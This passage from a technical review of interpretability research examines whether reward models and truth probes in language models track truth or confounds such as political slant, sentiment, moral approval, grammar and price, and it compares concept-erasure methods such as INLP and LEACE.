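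Three existing reward models, trained on human preferences, gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements. Those preferences might have been political, so the researchers trained new reward models only on pairs of true and false answers. They used four datasets: common misconceptions, claims from Wikipedia, school science, and simple facts written by language models. They paired each dataset with three sizes of Pythia, an older family of open models, for 12 combinations.

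To measure political slant, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, asking it to keep the two statements in each pair on the same topic and similar in style and length. One pair contrasts "Paid family leave should be mandated by law to support working parents" with "Paid family leave should be voluntary and determined by employers". Neither sentence has an agreed truth value, so a reward model that responded only to factual truth should show little preference between them.

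The researchers searched the truth datasets for political content, found that it made up about 2% of one and less than 1% of the others, and removed it. Even so, 11 of the 12 combinations favoured the left-leaning statements on average. The 12 results aren't independent, because they share the same test statements and model family.

### Is the slant about facts or about wording?

Ordinary differences in vocabulary could produce this result. For example, if "not" is more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, a reward model could learn to penalise "not" and so appear to have a political preference.

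Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier that counts words and sequences of up to three words. They trained it on the same truth datasets and had it score the political statements. When trained on the facts written by language models, it showed a similar slant, so wording may explain the slant for that dataset. With the other three datasets, its results had no clear relationship to those of the reward models.

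The control rules out individual words and short phrases as the main cause, but a language model can also detect a shared tone in texts with different vocabulary. Several of the right-leaning statements in the published sample describe harms, such as wasted taxes or dependence on the government, while their left-leaning partners describe benefits. If truth training also taught the reward models to score positive or reassuring text higher, they could score the left-leaning statements higher because of tone alone.

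Another explanation is that some left-leaning statements agree better with the evidence. For example, a left-leaning statement about climate change may assume a scientific finding that the other statement in the pair casts doubt on. A model that had learned to recognise truth would then be right to prefer the left-leaning statement. The preference also usually grew with model size, as it might if larger models have learned more relevant facts. But larger models are also better at learning associations, such as one between scientific writing and left-leaning opinions.

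The results by topic don't fit the factual explanation very well. In the researchers' regression, the estimated score for a right-leaning statement minus that for a left-leaning one equals an overall effect plus an effect for the topic.

| Topic | Overall effect | Topic effect | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.050 | −0.182 | −0.232 |
| Climate change | −0.050 | −0.016 | −0.066 |
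| Taxation | −0.050 | +0.081 | +0.031 |
| Death penalty | −0.050 | +0.201 | +0.151 |

If agreement with science were the main cause, climate change should be among the topics with the largest left slant. Its slant was close to the overall effect, while labor unions, where much of the dispute is about values, had a far larger one. On the death penalty, the models preferred the right-leaning view. This evidence weakens the factual explanation but doesn't refute it, because statements about unions can contain factual claims too.

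A crossed dataset, with facts that are awkward for each political side, could test the two explanations directly. In American politics, the fact that burning fossil fuels has warmed the planet is more awkward for the right. The fact that nuclear power causes fewer deaths than coal per unit of energy is more awkward for opponents of nuclear power, many of whom are on the left. A model that tracks truth should prefer both facts to their denials.

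### Topic, familiarity and refusal

Models give censored answers in reply to ordinary questions, and those answers are false because of the developer's training, not because of an instruction in the prompt. A probe that works on them is therefore less likely to depend on a researcher's template than one that works on the artificial items in most probing studies. Implanted facts are artificial too, but researchers know exactly what the model treated as true before and what they trained it on.

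The disadvantage is that the censored questions all concern Chinese politics, so subject varies along with truth and approval. A test set therefore also needs uncensored questions on the same subjects, such as when Hong Kong's metro opened. Otherwise a probe might only detect that a subject is sensitive.

Familiarity is harder to control for. Some censored facts may be rare in a model's training text, while an implanted falsehood appears in thousands of documents. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model assigned to a false answer predicted how well they could implant it, with r² near 0.6 on most measures. The false facts that the adversarial probe did not detect were also those that had sounded most plausible beforehand, so likelihood could explain part of their resemblance to real knowledge.

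Refusals create a selection problem, because a refusal contains no claim for a probe to judge. Dropping refusals leaves only the questions where censorship produced a false answer. Casademunt and colleagues tested versions of the models from which other developers had removed a direction associated with refusing. In Qwen3-VL-8B, refusals fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, but the share of answers containing a falsehood rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. In Qwen3-32B, that share fell from 36.6% to 23.4%. The answers that refusals replace may therefore be mostly true in one model and mostly false in another.

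Researchers could avoid refusals by writing a true and a false answer to each question and placing both in the model's reply, as von Klinski and colleagues did with their personas. This would also hold the topic fixed. But the main reason to study censored models is that they produce falsehoods themselves, and these answers would be written by the researchers.

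## Moral sentences crossed with grammar, price and other norms

Moral sentences, unlike censored facts, have no independent truth labels, but researchers can still vary moral value separately from properties they can check, such as a sentence's grammar or the price of an object it mentions. This tests whether a model's apparent moral signal is specific to morality or part of a broader signal for anything good.

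### Seventeen actions, four levels of grammar and four prices

*Value Entanglement* starts from 17 actions, of which seven are good, three neutral and seven bad. It presents each action in four versions, ranging from no grammatical errors to four or more. In the version with the most errors, "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" becomes "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." In a second set, every sentence is grammatical but mentions an irrelevant object at one of four prices. The kidney donor notices the nurse's watch, which is a $25 Casio in one version and a Patek Philippe worth tens of thousands of dollars in another.

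Each set has 68 sentences. Every action appears at every level, so moral value varies independently of grammar and price. One group of English speakers rated how moral the actions were, and another rated how grammatical the sentences were. The correlation between the average ratings was only 0.05. For example, people gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" −9.57 for morality and 8.22 for grammar, on scales from −10 to 10. The correlation between moral value and retail price was also 0.05.

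Models rated the same sentences on the same kind of scale. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, the correlation between moral and grammar ratings was 0.46. It gave the sentence about abandoned children −3.77 for grammar. It gave 9.29 to a sentence the paper quotes as "I used my retirement saving to fund clean water projects in drought-stricken villages". People gave that version only 4.95, and "saving" lacks its final "s".

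The table gives the correlations of six models' grammar and price ratings with the right answer and with morality.

| Model | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Price ratings and actual price | Price ratings and the model's moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
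| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one set of ratings that another set accounts for. In Qwen2.5-7B, morality accounts for about 20% of the variation in grammar ratings. It accounts for 53% of the variation in price ratings, while the price itself accounts for 9%.

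The models rated sentences as less grammatical when they described bad acts, but bad grammar had almost no effect on their moral ratings. Qwen2.5-7B's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's moral ratings and 0.06 with people's grammar ratings, and the other models' moral ratings showed just as little influence from grammar. The researchers suggest that training may emphasise moral judgment more than grammatical judgment, but they aren't certain of the reason.

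The largest closed models show almost no confusion between the properties in their ratings. The researchers suspect that the confusion persists inside these models, because an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector, does confuse the properties. Positions along its grammar direction correlated at 0.68 with human moral ratings and only 0.14 with human grammar ratings. This evidence is indirect, since the embedding model is not the model that gave the ratings.

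### Sentiment, rarity and instructions

The models could be responding to sentiment instead of morality. To test this, the researchers wrote 17 morally neutral scenes, from a hot bath on a cold day to a decomposing rat behind a cupboard, and crossed them with grammar and price in the same way. In the 11 models whose moral and grammar ratings were significantly correlated, grammar had an average correlation of 0.18 with pleasantness and 0.37 with morality.

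Sentiment explains more of the price results. In Qwen2.5-7B, price ratings correlated at 0.85 with the pleasantness of neutral scenes and at 0.73 with morality. Pleasantness correlated significantly with price ratings in 8 of the 19 models that confused price with morality.

The cheerful and gloomy clauses described earlier provide another check. They lowered the correlation between morality and pleasantness from 1.00 to 0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the price set, based on ratings from Claude Opus 4.8 rather than people. After statistical adjustment for the remaining correlation, Qwen2.5-7B's moral ratings still correlated with its grammar ratings at 0.30 and with its price ratings at 0.46. The researchers conclude that the effect reflects moral value rather than general sentiment. That is reasonable for grammar, but the neutral scenes show that pleasantness alone can produce the effect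 on price ratings in some models.

Rarity in training text doesn't explain the correlation between Qwen2.5-7B's moral and grammar ratings, though ungrammatical sentences and immoral acts might both be rare. The researchers measured rarity by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. The correlation was 0.49 with perplexity held constant statistically, and 0.40 with sentences chosen to have similar perplexity at each level of grammar.

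Clearer instructions often removed the confusion. When the models reasoned step by step before rating, none of the 11 models still had a significant correlation between morality and grammar, and only 4 of the 19 still had one between morality and price. Adding a definition of economic value that told the model to ignore moral and emotional connotations lowered OLMo's correlation from 0.89 to 0.01, so OLMo may just have misread the original request to rate the "value" of a "good". Gemma 3 4B's correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.95 with the definition, so that misreading can't fully explain its results.

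### Inside the model

The researchers also looked for the confusion in the activations of several open models. They computed a moral direction as the difference between the mean activations for 48 very good actions and 48 very bad ones, and found directions for grammar and price from separate examples. They then measured where the 68 sentences in each set fell along these directions.

Because the sets are crossed, correlations here are more informative than those behind the Valence-Assent Axis. A direction that tracked only grammar would give good and bad actions the same average position. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, positions along the moral and grammar directions correlated most strongly at layer 21 of 28 (0.75). Morality strongly affected positions along the grammar direction, but grammar had no significant effect on positions along the moral direction, the same asymmetry as in the ratings.

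The price results are harder to interpret. The correlation between positions along the moral and price directions was 0.37 at layer 9 but −0.80 at layer 17, where objects in stories about good acts lay towards the cheap end of the price direction. Two other models showed a similar reversal. Yet in the final ratings, objects in good stories came out as more expensive, so the activations in a single middle layer can't explain those ratings.

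To test whether the moral direction affects the other ratings, the researchers changed each activation x during the rating task to

x′ = x − α(d · x)d,

where d is the moral direction with unit length. Ordinary ablation uses α = 1, which sets the activation's position along d to zero. The researchers used α = 2, which they call double ablation. It reverses the position, so an activation at 3 moves to −3. They chose it because ordinary ablation didn't reliably change the models' moral ratings. They don't know why, but suggest that the models may represent morality strongly or in several places.

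Double ablation in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B lowered the correlation between its moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. It also improved the model's grammar and price ratings. At the best layer, the correlation between price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, didn't change significantly.

The researchers conclude that moral information normally interferes with the other judgments. The improvement supports this, but reversing a signal is different from removing it. Suppose a price rating is p + m, where p depends on the price and m on morality, and a share f of m passes through the ablated direction. The rating after ablation is then

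p + (1 − αf)m.

If half of the moral influence passes through this direction (f = 0.5), ordinary ablation halves the influence and double ablation cancels it. If all of it does (f = 1), ordinary ablation would cancel the influence and double ablation would reverse it, so good stories would make objects seem cheaper. The better price ratings therefore fit a model in which only part of the moral influence passes through this direction.

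### Three things a moral component could respond to

Grammar and price have little to do with how people behave. Prudence and good manners are closer to morality because they also provide standards for judging conduct. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) compares moral judgments with these other kinds.

The researchers studied 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In each model, they had already found ten attention heads that affect how it completes prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". These heads could be responding to moral content, to judgments of conduct under any norm, or only to the word "morally".

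The researchers wrote new pairs of phrases that differ by one to three tokens. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and the researchers kept the 227 pairs on which the annotators mostly agreed.

| Kind of pair | Number | Better version | Change in the worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting a crying child at the playground | "Mocking" replaces "comforting" |
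| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting the tent before the first camping trip | "Forgetting" replaces "inspecting" |
| Manners | 22 | Greeting the host when you arrive at a party | "Avoiding" replaces "greeting" |
| Taste | 24 | Trimming the hedges in front of a historic mansion | "Hacking" replaces "trimming" |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | "Trusting" replaces "verifying" |
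| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain | "Severe drought" replaces "steady rain" |

Standards of prudence, manners, taste and evidence are all normative, meaning they concern how things should be done. Annotators rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference in each pair was a moral one. The average was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the other normative pairs.

Each phrase appears twice, once followed by "is morally" and once by only "is". Two fixed example sentences come before it, one ending in "good" and one in "bad", so that the model is likely to continue with an evaluative word. The phrase's score is the total probability of 14 favourable words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus the total probability of 14 unfavourable ones, such as "wrong". The gap is the better version's score minus the worse version's score.

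To measure a head's effect, the researchers ran the worse version but replaced that head's output with its output from the better version, then recorded the change in the score. They divided the size of each effect by the total for all heads on that pair. For example, if three heads have effects of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Using shares removes an overall difference in effect size that had appeared in earlier tests against descriptive pairs. In the models without instruction tuning, almost all effects were larger on the moral pairs, so nearly every head had looked moral.

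The three explanations make different predictions about the ten heads' combined share.

| What the heads respond to | Prediction with "morally" | Prediction without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Larger share on moral pairs than on other normative pairs | Larger share on moral pairs than on other normative pairs |
| Judgment by any norm | Equal shares on moral and other normative pairs, and a smaller share on descriptive pairs | Equal shares on moral and other normative pairs, and a smaller share on descriptive pairs |
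| The word "morally" | Large share on all pairs | No larger share than that of ten random heads |

### One set of heads for cruelty and bad manners

Pooled over the 14 models, the ratio of the share on moral pairs to the share on other normative pairs was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The heads were therefore no more involved in moral judgments than in judgments about tents, hosts and hedges. This result is more convincing because the researchers originally chose the heads using moral pairs, which should have favoured heads more involved in moral judgments.

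The word "morally" doesn't explain the heads' effect either. Without it, replacing the heads' outputs with average values still removed 18% of the gap on moral pairs and 21% on other normative pairs, compared with 23% and 28% with the word included. The reductions without "morally" were four to five times those from ten random heads.

Even "normative" may be too narrow. The heads had about a fifth larger share on normative pairs than on descriptive ones, as the second explanation predicts. But the descriptive pairs are about things, while most of the others are about someone's actions. Liga and colleagues therefore added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing a village raffle. Without "morally", the heads' share on these pairs was the same as on normative pairs. With "morally", it was about halfway between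 normative and descriptive pairs. The heads thus respond to what is good or bad for people as well as to how people behave.

The researchers also tested 400 scenarios from ETHICS, the dataset that supplied the ethical truths in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Some scenarios are acceptable, such as training a dog to shake hands, and others are unacceptable, such as smothering a baby. Disabling the ten heads removed 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' scores for the two groups, while disabling random heads removed 1% to 3%. A probe trained on ETHICS labels could therefore be detecting a general evaluation.

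The heads matter less when a model chooses between two versions labelled A and B. On this task, disabling them did more damage than disabling any of 20 random sets of heads in only about half the models. The strongest results therefore concern judgments that a model expresses in words such as "good" and "wrong".

Liga and colleagues also found a shared direction, which is the difference of means between the better and worse versions of the normative pairs, excluding the moral pairs. Adding it three quarters of the way through the model raised the scores of both versions in other pairs, whether moral, normative or descriptive. In all 14 models, the increase was between 40% and 240% of the gap between the better and worse versions.

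A direction computed only from moral pairs had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94 with the direction computed from the other normative pairs. A moral probe built by difference of means could therefore point nearly the same way as a probe for good camping and gardening habits, so good performance on moral sentences can't establish that the probe detects anything specifically moral.

### When the probe reads the word "morally"

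The heads didn't depend on the word "morally", but sparse autoencoder features did. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned set. Liga and colleagues selected features that had separated earlier moral prompts from neutral ones, then measured how active these features were at the last token of the new prompts.

When prompts ended in "morally", the features were 70% to 99% as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones. They responded strongly even to prompts such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally". Removing "morally" cut their activity on moral phrases to between 1% and 33% of its earlier level.

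In the deeper layers, the cue word "ethically" activated the features about four fifths as strongly as "morally" did, "socially" about half as strongly and "logically" about a third as strongly. The features hardly responded when the prompt started with "Morally speaking" and ended with "is", so they were mainly detecting the word at the position where the researchers measured their activity.

If moral prompts end in "morally" and neutral ones end in "typically", any probe that reads the last token can separate them without using the rest of the sentence. Giving both groups the same ending prevents this. Testing the probe on moral phrases without "morally" would also show whether it relies on that word.

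The feature results are weaker evidence about moral representations in general, because the autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions of each pair. The models may represent moral content in a part of the activation that the autoencoders miss.

### A small effect of the moral category

The models can distinguish moral matters from other ones even though they use the same heads to evaluate both. After a few examples, each model completed "[phrase] is a matter of" with the annotators' choice of standard in 81% to 92% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing among the five standards.

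This knowledge has a small effect on the verdict. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues used a Jacobian lens to find a direction associated with moral words such as "morality" and "ethics". Removing it, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, reduced the gap on moral pairs by 2% to 11%. In seven of the eight models, the reduction was larger on moral pairs than on other pairs.

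The researchers also wrote 23 pairs of "twins" that share a scenario but differ in who might be harmed. In one pair, a driver doesn't fasten either a child's seatbelt, which is a moral matter, or their own, which is a matter of prudence. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time, so it wasn't relying only on the topic.

Recognising a moral matter is different from judging it to be right. When the researchers added a direction that separates moral phrases from other normative ones, the models became more likely to call a matter moral but rated every kind of phrase less favourably. A moral probe might therefore detect a moral subject, a favourable verdict or a mixture of the two, depending on which groups it was trained to separate.

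Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, also controlled for another kind of norm. They divided morality into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they took the difference of means between scenarios involving it and matched violations of social convention. The resulting directions distinguish, for example, harming someone from breaking a custom. They aren't designed to distinguish good behaviour from bad, so a model could have them and still use a shared process for reaching verdicts.

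### Moral or merely emotional

Emotion is another possible explanation that these norms don't control for. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six linear probes, one for each of the five moral foundations and one for liberty, on the small open model OLMo-2 1B. Each probe separated moral sentences from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic.

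The average cosine between the six probe directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts that Reblitz-Richardson built in the same way. The moral directions therefore share something beyond what distinguishes any distinctive content from neutral text. If each direction combined one shared component with a separate component at right angles to everything else, a cosine of 0.26 would mean that the shared component makes up 26% of each direction's squared length.

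The shared component could be morality, but Reblitz-Richardson notes that the controls don't rule out "generic affective salience", or how emotionally striking a text is. Sentences about cruelty, betrayal and oppression are all more emotional than neutral sentences on the same topics. Six probes could each pick up this difference and so have similar directions.

The pleasantness checks in *Value Entanglement* don't close this gap, because they compare pleasant scenes with unpleasant ones, and a very happy scene and a horrifying one can both be more emotional than a dull one. A suitable control would train more probes to separate emotional but morally neutral sentences from dull ones. Each probe could use a different emotion, such as grief after a natural death, fear during a storm, or joy at a reunion. If the directions of these probes were as similar to the moral directions as the moral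 directions are to one another, emotion would be enough to explain the shared component.

### Adding truth to the designs

None of these studies varies truth. A model can't determine whether "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" is true, and "Comforting a crying child at the playground" is a phrase with no truth value. The designs can therefore separate morality from grammar, price or prudence, but not approval from truth.

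Descriptive claims about moral practice would add the missing factor, truth. They concern what people have done, allowed or condemned, so researchers can use historical records and surveys to label them true or false while the content remains morally charged. Such claims could replace the actions in *Value Entanglement*.

| | People approve of what it describes | People disapprove of what it describes |
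|---|---|---|
| True | Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s | British ships carried enslaved Africans across the Atlantic in the 1730s |
| False | Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1730s | British ships carried enslaved Africans across the Atlantic in the 1930s |

They could then write each statement in a grammatical and an ungrammatical version. Code truth t and approval s as +1 or −1, as in the first worked example, and let g be +1 for good grammar and −1 for bad. A statement's position along the moral direction would be roughly

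a t + b s + c g.

With equal numbers of all eight combinations, a is half the difference between the average positions of true and false statements, and researchers can find b and c the same way. If only b is clearly above zero, the direction tracks approval of the content. If both a and b are clearly above zero, it mixes truth with approval. If all three are, that would suggest a signal for anything that is good in some respect.

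Informed readers know the dates above, so the set also needs facts that people get wrong, to separate truth from endorsement. For example, the US murder rate was much lower in 2014 than in 1991, but around 2014 most Americans told pollsters that crime was rising.

Changing the subject of a minimal pair can reverse which version is true while the edited words stay the same. For example, caring parents comfort crying children, but bullies mock them, so the "mock" version is true when bullies are the subject. A researcher could ask the model whether each statement is true or false, then copy the outputs of the ten heads from the "comfort" version to the "mock" version, as Liga and colleagues did. The table shows how the answer should change.

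| Statement about | True version | If the heads carry truth | If the heads carry approval and it affects the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring parents | Comfort | Towards "true" | Towards "true" |
| Bullies | Mock | Towards "false" | Towards "true" |

If the heads carry approval but the model doesn't use it when judging facts, neither answer should change much. The analysis would have to keep the sign of each effect, because the shares in the original study use only its size and would look the same in both columns. The answer words would also have to change, because the original lists include "right" and "wrong", which can refer to either morality or correctness.

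## Erasing sentiment before training a probe

Crossed datasets separate truth from sentiment through the choice of sentences, whereas concept erasure alters the activations so that a linear probe can no longer detect sentiment in them. If a new truth probe still works on the altered activations, it must be using something other than the sentiment signal that the eraser removed. Fitting the eraser still requires enough unpleasant truths and pleasant falsehoods, because otherwise it also removes much of the truth signal.

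### The procedure

1. Label a set of statements for sentiment, for example with average human ratings.
2. Record the model's activations for these statements and fit an eraser, a function that changes activations so that sentiment is no longer readable.
3. Apply the eraser to a second set of statements, which have truth labels, and train a new truth probe on the result.
4. Apply the same eraser to a third set, and test the new probe separately on true and pleasant, true and unpleasant, false and pleasant, and false and unpleasant statements.

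The probe has to be trained after erasure, because an old probe's score on the erased data shows how much that probe relied on sentiment, not how much information about truth is left. The third set has to be separate because an eraser can look perfect on the data used to fit it.

The same steps work for approval if you have labels for it. Erasing sentiment doesn't erase approval, or vice versa. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is unpleasant but widely endorsed, so a truth probe that still works after sentiment is erased could still be detecting endorsement.

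### Two ways to erase a property

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe for sentiment and ablates the probe's direction, which sets each activation's position along it to zero. INLP then trains another sentiment probe on the new activations, removes its direction, and repeats until probes do no better than guessing. This can take many rounds. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to remove 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, an older language model. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a probe could still beat guessing.

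Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed only 17 dimensions for the same categories. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that varies with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a label s with two values, the formula simplifies to

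r(x) = x − c [cᵀΣ⁺(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁺c],

where c is the covariance between the activations and s, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations (Σ⁺ is its inverse, or the nearest equivalent if it has none). The first bracket is the best linear prediction of the item's label relative to the average. LEACE uses it to estimate the part of the activation that goes with the label, and subtracts that part.

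After LEACE, pleasant and unpleasant statements have the same average activation. Belrose and colleagues prove that when, and only when, these averages are equal, no linear classifier can predict whether a statement is pleasant better than a constant guess. This holds for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations.

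LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose pleasant statements lie at +3 or −3 along some direction and unpleasant ones at +1 or −1, with each value equally common. Both groups average zero, so LEACE changes nothing. A small neural network could still separate them by their distance from zero.

It also covers only the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the erased signal is strong, the squared difference remaining between the group averages on new data grows in proportion to d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and many crossed datasets contain only a few hundred sentences, so a sentiment eraser fitted on one of them could leave a lot of sentiment signal in new data. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings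 Work?* (2026) checks for remaining signal by training new linear and neural-network probes on held-out documents.

### What happens when truth and approval correlate

In the earlier worked example, truth t and approval s correlate at 0.9, and an item's activation is x = t u + k s v. Approved items are mostly true, so the truth axis also varies with approval, and the covariance is c = 0.9u + kv. Without noise, a linear probe can predict s exactly, and LEACE gives

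r(x) = t u + k s v − s(0.9u + kv) = (t − 0.9s)u.

Erasure removes the approval axis and most of the variation along the truth axis. The variance of t − 0.9s is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or 19% of the original variance of t. The table gives the score that remains in each cell. Its last column is for a model that stores only the sum t + ks on a single axis.

| Cell | Share of ordinary items | Eraser fitted on ordinary data | Eraser fitted on balanced data | Single shared axis, either eraser |
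|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, approved | 47.5% | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| True, disapproved | 2.5% | 1.9 | 1 | 0 |
| False, approved | 2.5% | −1.9 | −1 | 0 |
| False, disapproved | 47.5% | −0.1 | −1 | 0 |

With the first eraser, every score still has the right sign, but the margin for ordinary items has dropped from 1 to 0.1, so a little noise is enough to hide it. With k = 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 along each axis, the accuracy of a difference-of-means probe on ordinary data falls from about 95% before erasure to 59% afterwards. A researcher might correctly conclude that the probe had been detecting approval, but wrongly conclude that the model hardly represents truth. The truth axis alone would give an accuracy of 98%.

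The mismatched items are misleading in the opposite direction. The new probe classifies more than 99.9% of them correctly, better than a probe that used only truth, because its score now counts approval negatively and the true statements among these items are the disapproved ones. Among true statements, its AUROC for approval is about 0.01, whereas a probe that ignored approval would score 0.5.

Fitting the eraser on equal numbers of items from all four cells avoids both problems. Truth and approval are then uncorrelated, so c = kv and LEACE leaves t u. This method requires the same mismatched items as a crossed design, but the items don't need truth labels if the researcher has another reason to expect truth and approval to be unrelated in the fitting data.

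Balanced data makes erasure unnecessary only if the truth and approval axes are perpendicular, because only then does training on it remove the approval part of the probe's direction. If the angle between the axes has a cosine of 0.7, a difference-of-means probe trained on balanced data scores an item t + 0.7ks. At k = 2 this is t + 1.4s, which is wrong for every mismatched item. Erasing approval first leaves only t, but its strength relative to the noise falls to 71% of what it was. The closer the axes are, the more of the truth signal erasure removes, and if they coincide it removes all of it.

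For moral sentences labelled by people's verdicts, truth (t) and acceptance (s) always match, so the data can't be balanced. Erasing acceptance leaves t − s, which is zero for every sentence.

### When the eraser relies on a probe

INLP has an additional weakness, because it removes whatever direction its sentiment probe happens to find. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that such a probe can use truth even when sentiment alone would give it perfect accuracy. (They write about any main task and any unwanted concept. Here the task is truth and the concept is sentiment.)

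The proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the closest items. If truth and sentiment match among those items, tilting the sentiment probe towards truth widens the margin, so INLP removes a mixture of the two. The remaining information is also mixed, so later rounds can't remove the rest of sentiment without removing more truth, and enough rounds can destroy both.

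To test this, Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to classifiers that didn't use the unwanted concept, so ideal erasure would not have affected their accuracy. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". When contradiction and negation were correlated in the data given to INLP, the classifier ended up guessing at random.

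Stopping erasure early can leave a classifier more dependent on the concept than it was at the start. In a synthetic task, the classifier detected number words and the concept was sentence length, with the two labels matching in 80% of items. By the round when accuracy dropped, changing the concept in the text changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains a representation to support the main task while preventing a probe from predicting the concept. This left much of the concept in place. They show that a probe can do just as poorly on a representation that still contains the concept as on one that doesn't, while the representation that contains it gives the main classifier a wider margin.

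They propose a spuriousness score to detect these failures:

ψ = |1 − A/A*|.

A is the classifier's accuracy on the mismatched items, and A* is a clean classifier's accuracy on the same items. The clean classifier is trained on items that all have the same value of the concept, which for a truth probe could mean approved statements only. A probe with 60% accuracy scores 0.33 if the clean classifier's accuracy is 90%.

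The ψ score works well on ordinary probes, but it can miss the reversed approval signal that LEACE leaves behind. In the noisy example, the probe trained after erasure still gives very different scores to approved and disapproved truths, even though ψ falls from 0.99 to 0.02, which suggests success. A probe trained after erasure therefore also needs a test of whether it ranks items by approval among true statements and among false ones.

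### Erasing within true statements and within false ones

He and colleagues prove that the conflict in the worked example is unavoidable. If most approved statements are true, any score that is higher for true statements and otherwise unrelated to approval will also be higher on average for approved statements. After ordinary erasure, no linear score can have that difference. A linear score can still be higher for true statements only if it cancels the difference by depending on approval among true statements, among false ones, or both.

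Switching to another linear eraser with the same goal doesn't help. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes a method that erases the concept while keeping the covariance between the activations and the main label. He et al. show that this method must leave the same kind of dependence.

They instead propose task-conditional LEACE, which erases only the variation that goes with approval among statements with the same truth label. In the worked example, both the true and the false statements vary with approval along v. On the unbalanced data, the method removes that variation and leaves t(u + 0.9kv), which depends only on truth. Approved statements still score higher on average, but only because more of them are true. Fitting the eraser requires a truth label for every statement and enough mismatched statements to estimate the variation within each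 truth label.

He and colleagues tested the method on images. In one dataset of 19,237 chest X-rays, the task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) after erasing whether the patient had a chest tube. Tubes appear in 1,253 of the 3,196 images with pneumothorax but in only 170 of the others. After ordinary LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure had seemed to work because a classifier given only the activations was worse at detecting tubes than one given only the diagnosis. The new method recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear probes had lost, without revealing much more about the tubes than LEACE did.

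Belrose and colleagues had seen a related effect in text. They erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies and used a classifier to predict each person's profession. A measure of how differently the classifier recognised men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the erased activations, the measure rose to 0.158. A new truth probe trained on activations with approval erased could recover approval in the same way.

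*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) contains the closest existing test of the full procedure. In one experiment, the probe had to detect whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, and the confound was whether it was positive about the food. The two labels matched in 90% of the training reviews. Klein removed the food signal within each service class, trained a logistic regression probe on the result, and applied it to reviews that people had rewritten to change only the opinion of the food.

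For Qwen2.5-7B, these edits moved the most accurate ordinary probe's score by 69% of the gap between good and bad service, and the best erased probe's score by 34%. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 41% and 11%. The AUROC for service fell by at most 0.007. Part of the improvement came from choosing the probe by its results on mismatched reviews, which even without erasure lowered the figure to 54% for Qwen and 26% for Gemma. The food results rest on only 86 edited reviews, but erasing gender from a probe for occupation also helped.

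Balanced training without erasure worked at least as well. When the food and service labels matched in only half of the training reviews, the edits moved the most accurate Qwen probes by 2% to 28% on average, though the shift was often larger for individual reviews. Balancing the probe's training data therefore looks like the better first step if a researcher can collect enough mismatched statements, and erasure can then be added.

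### Sentiment outside the erased direction

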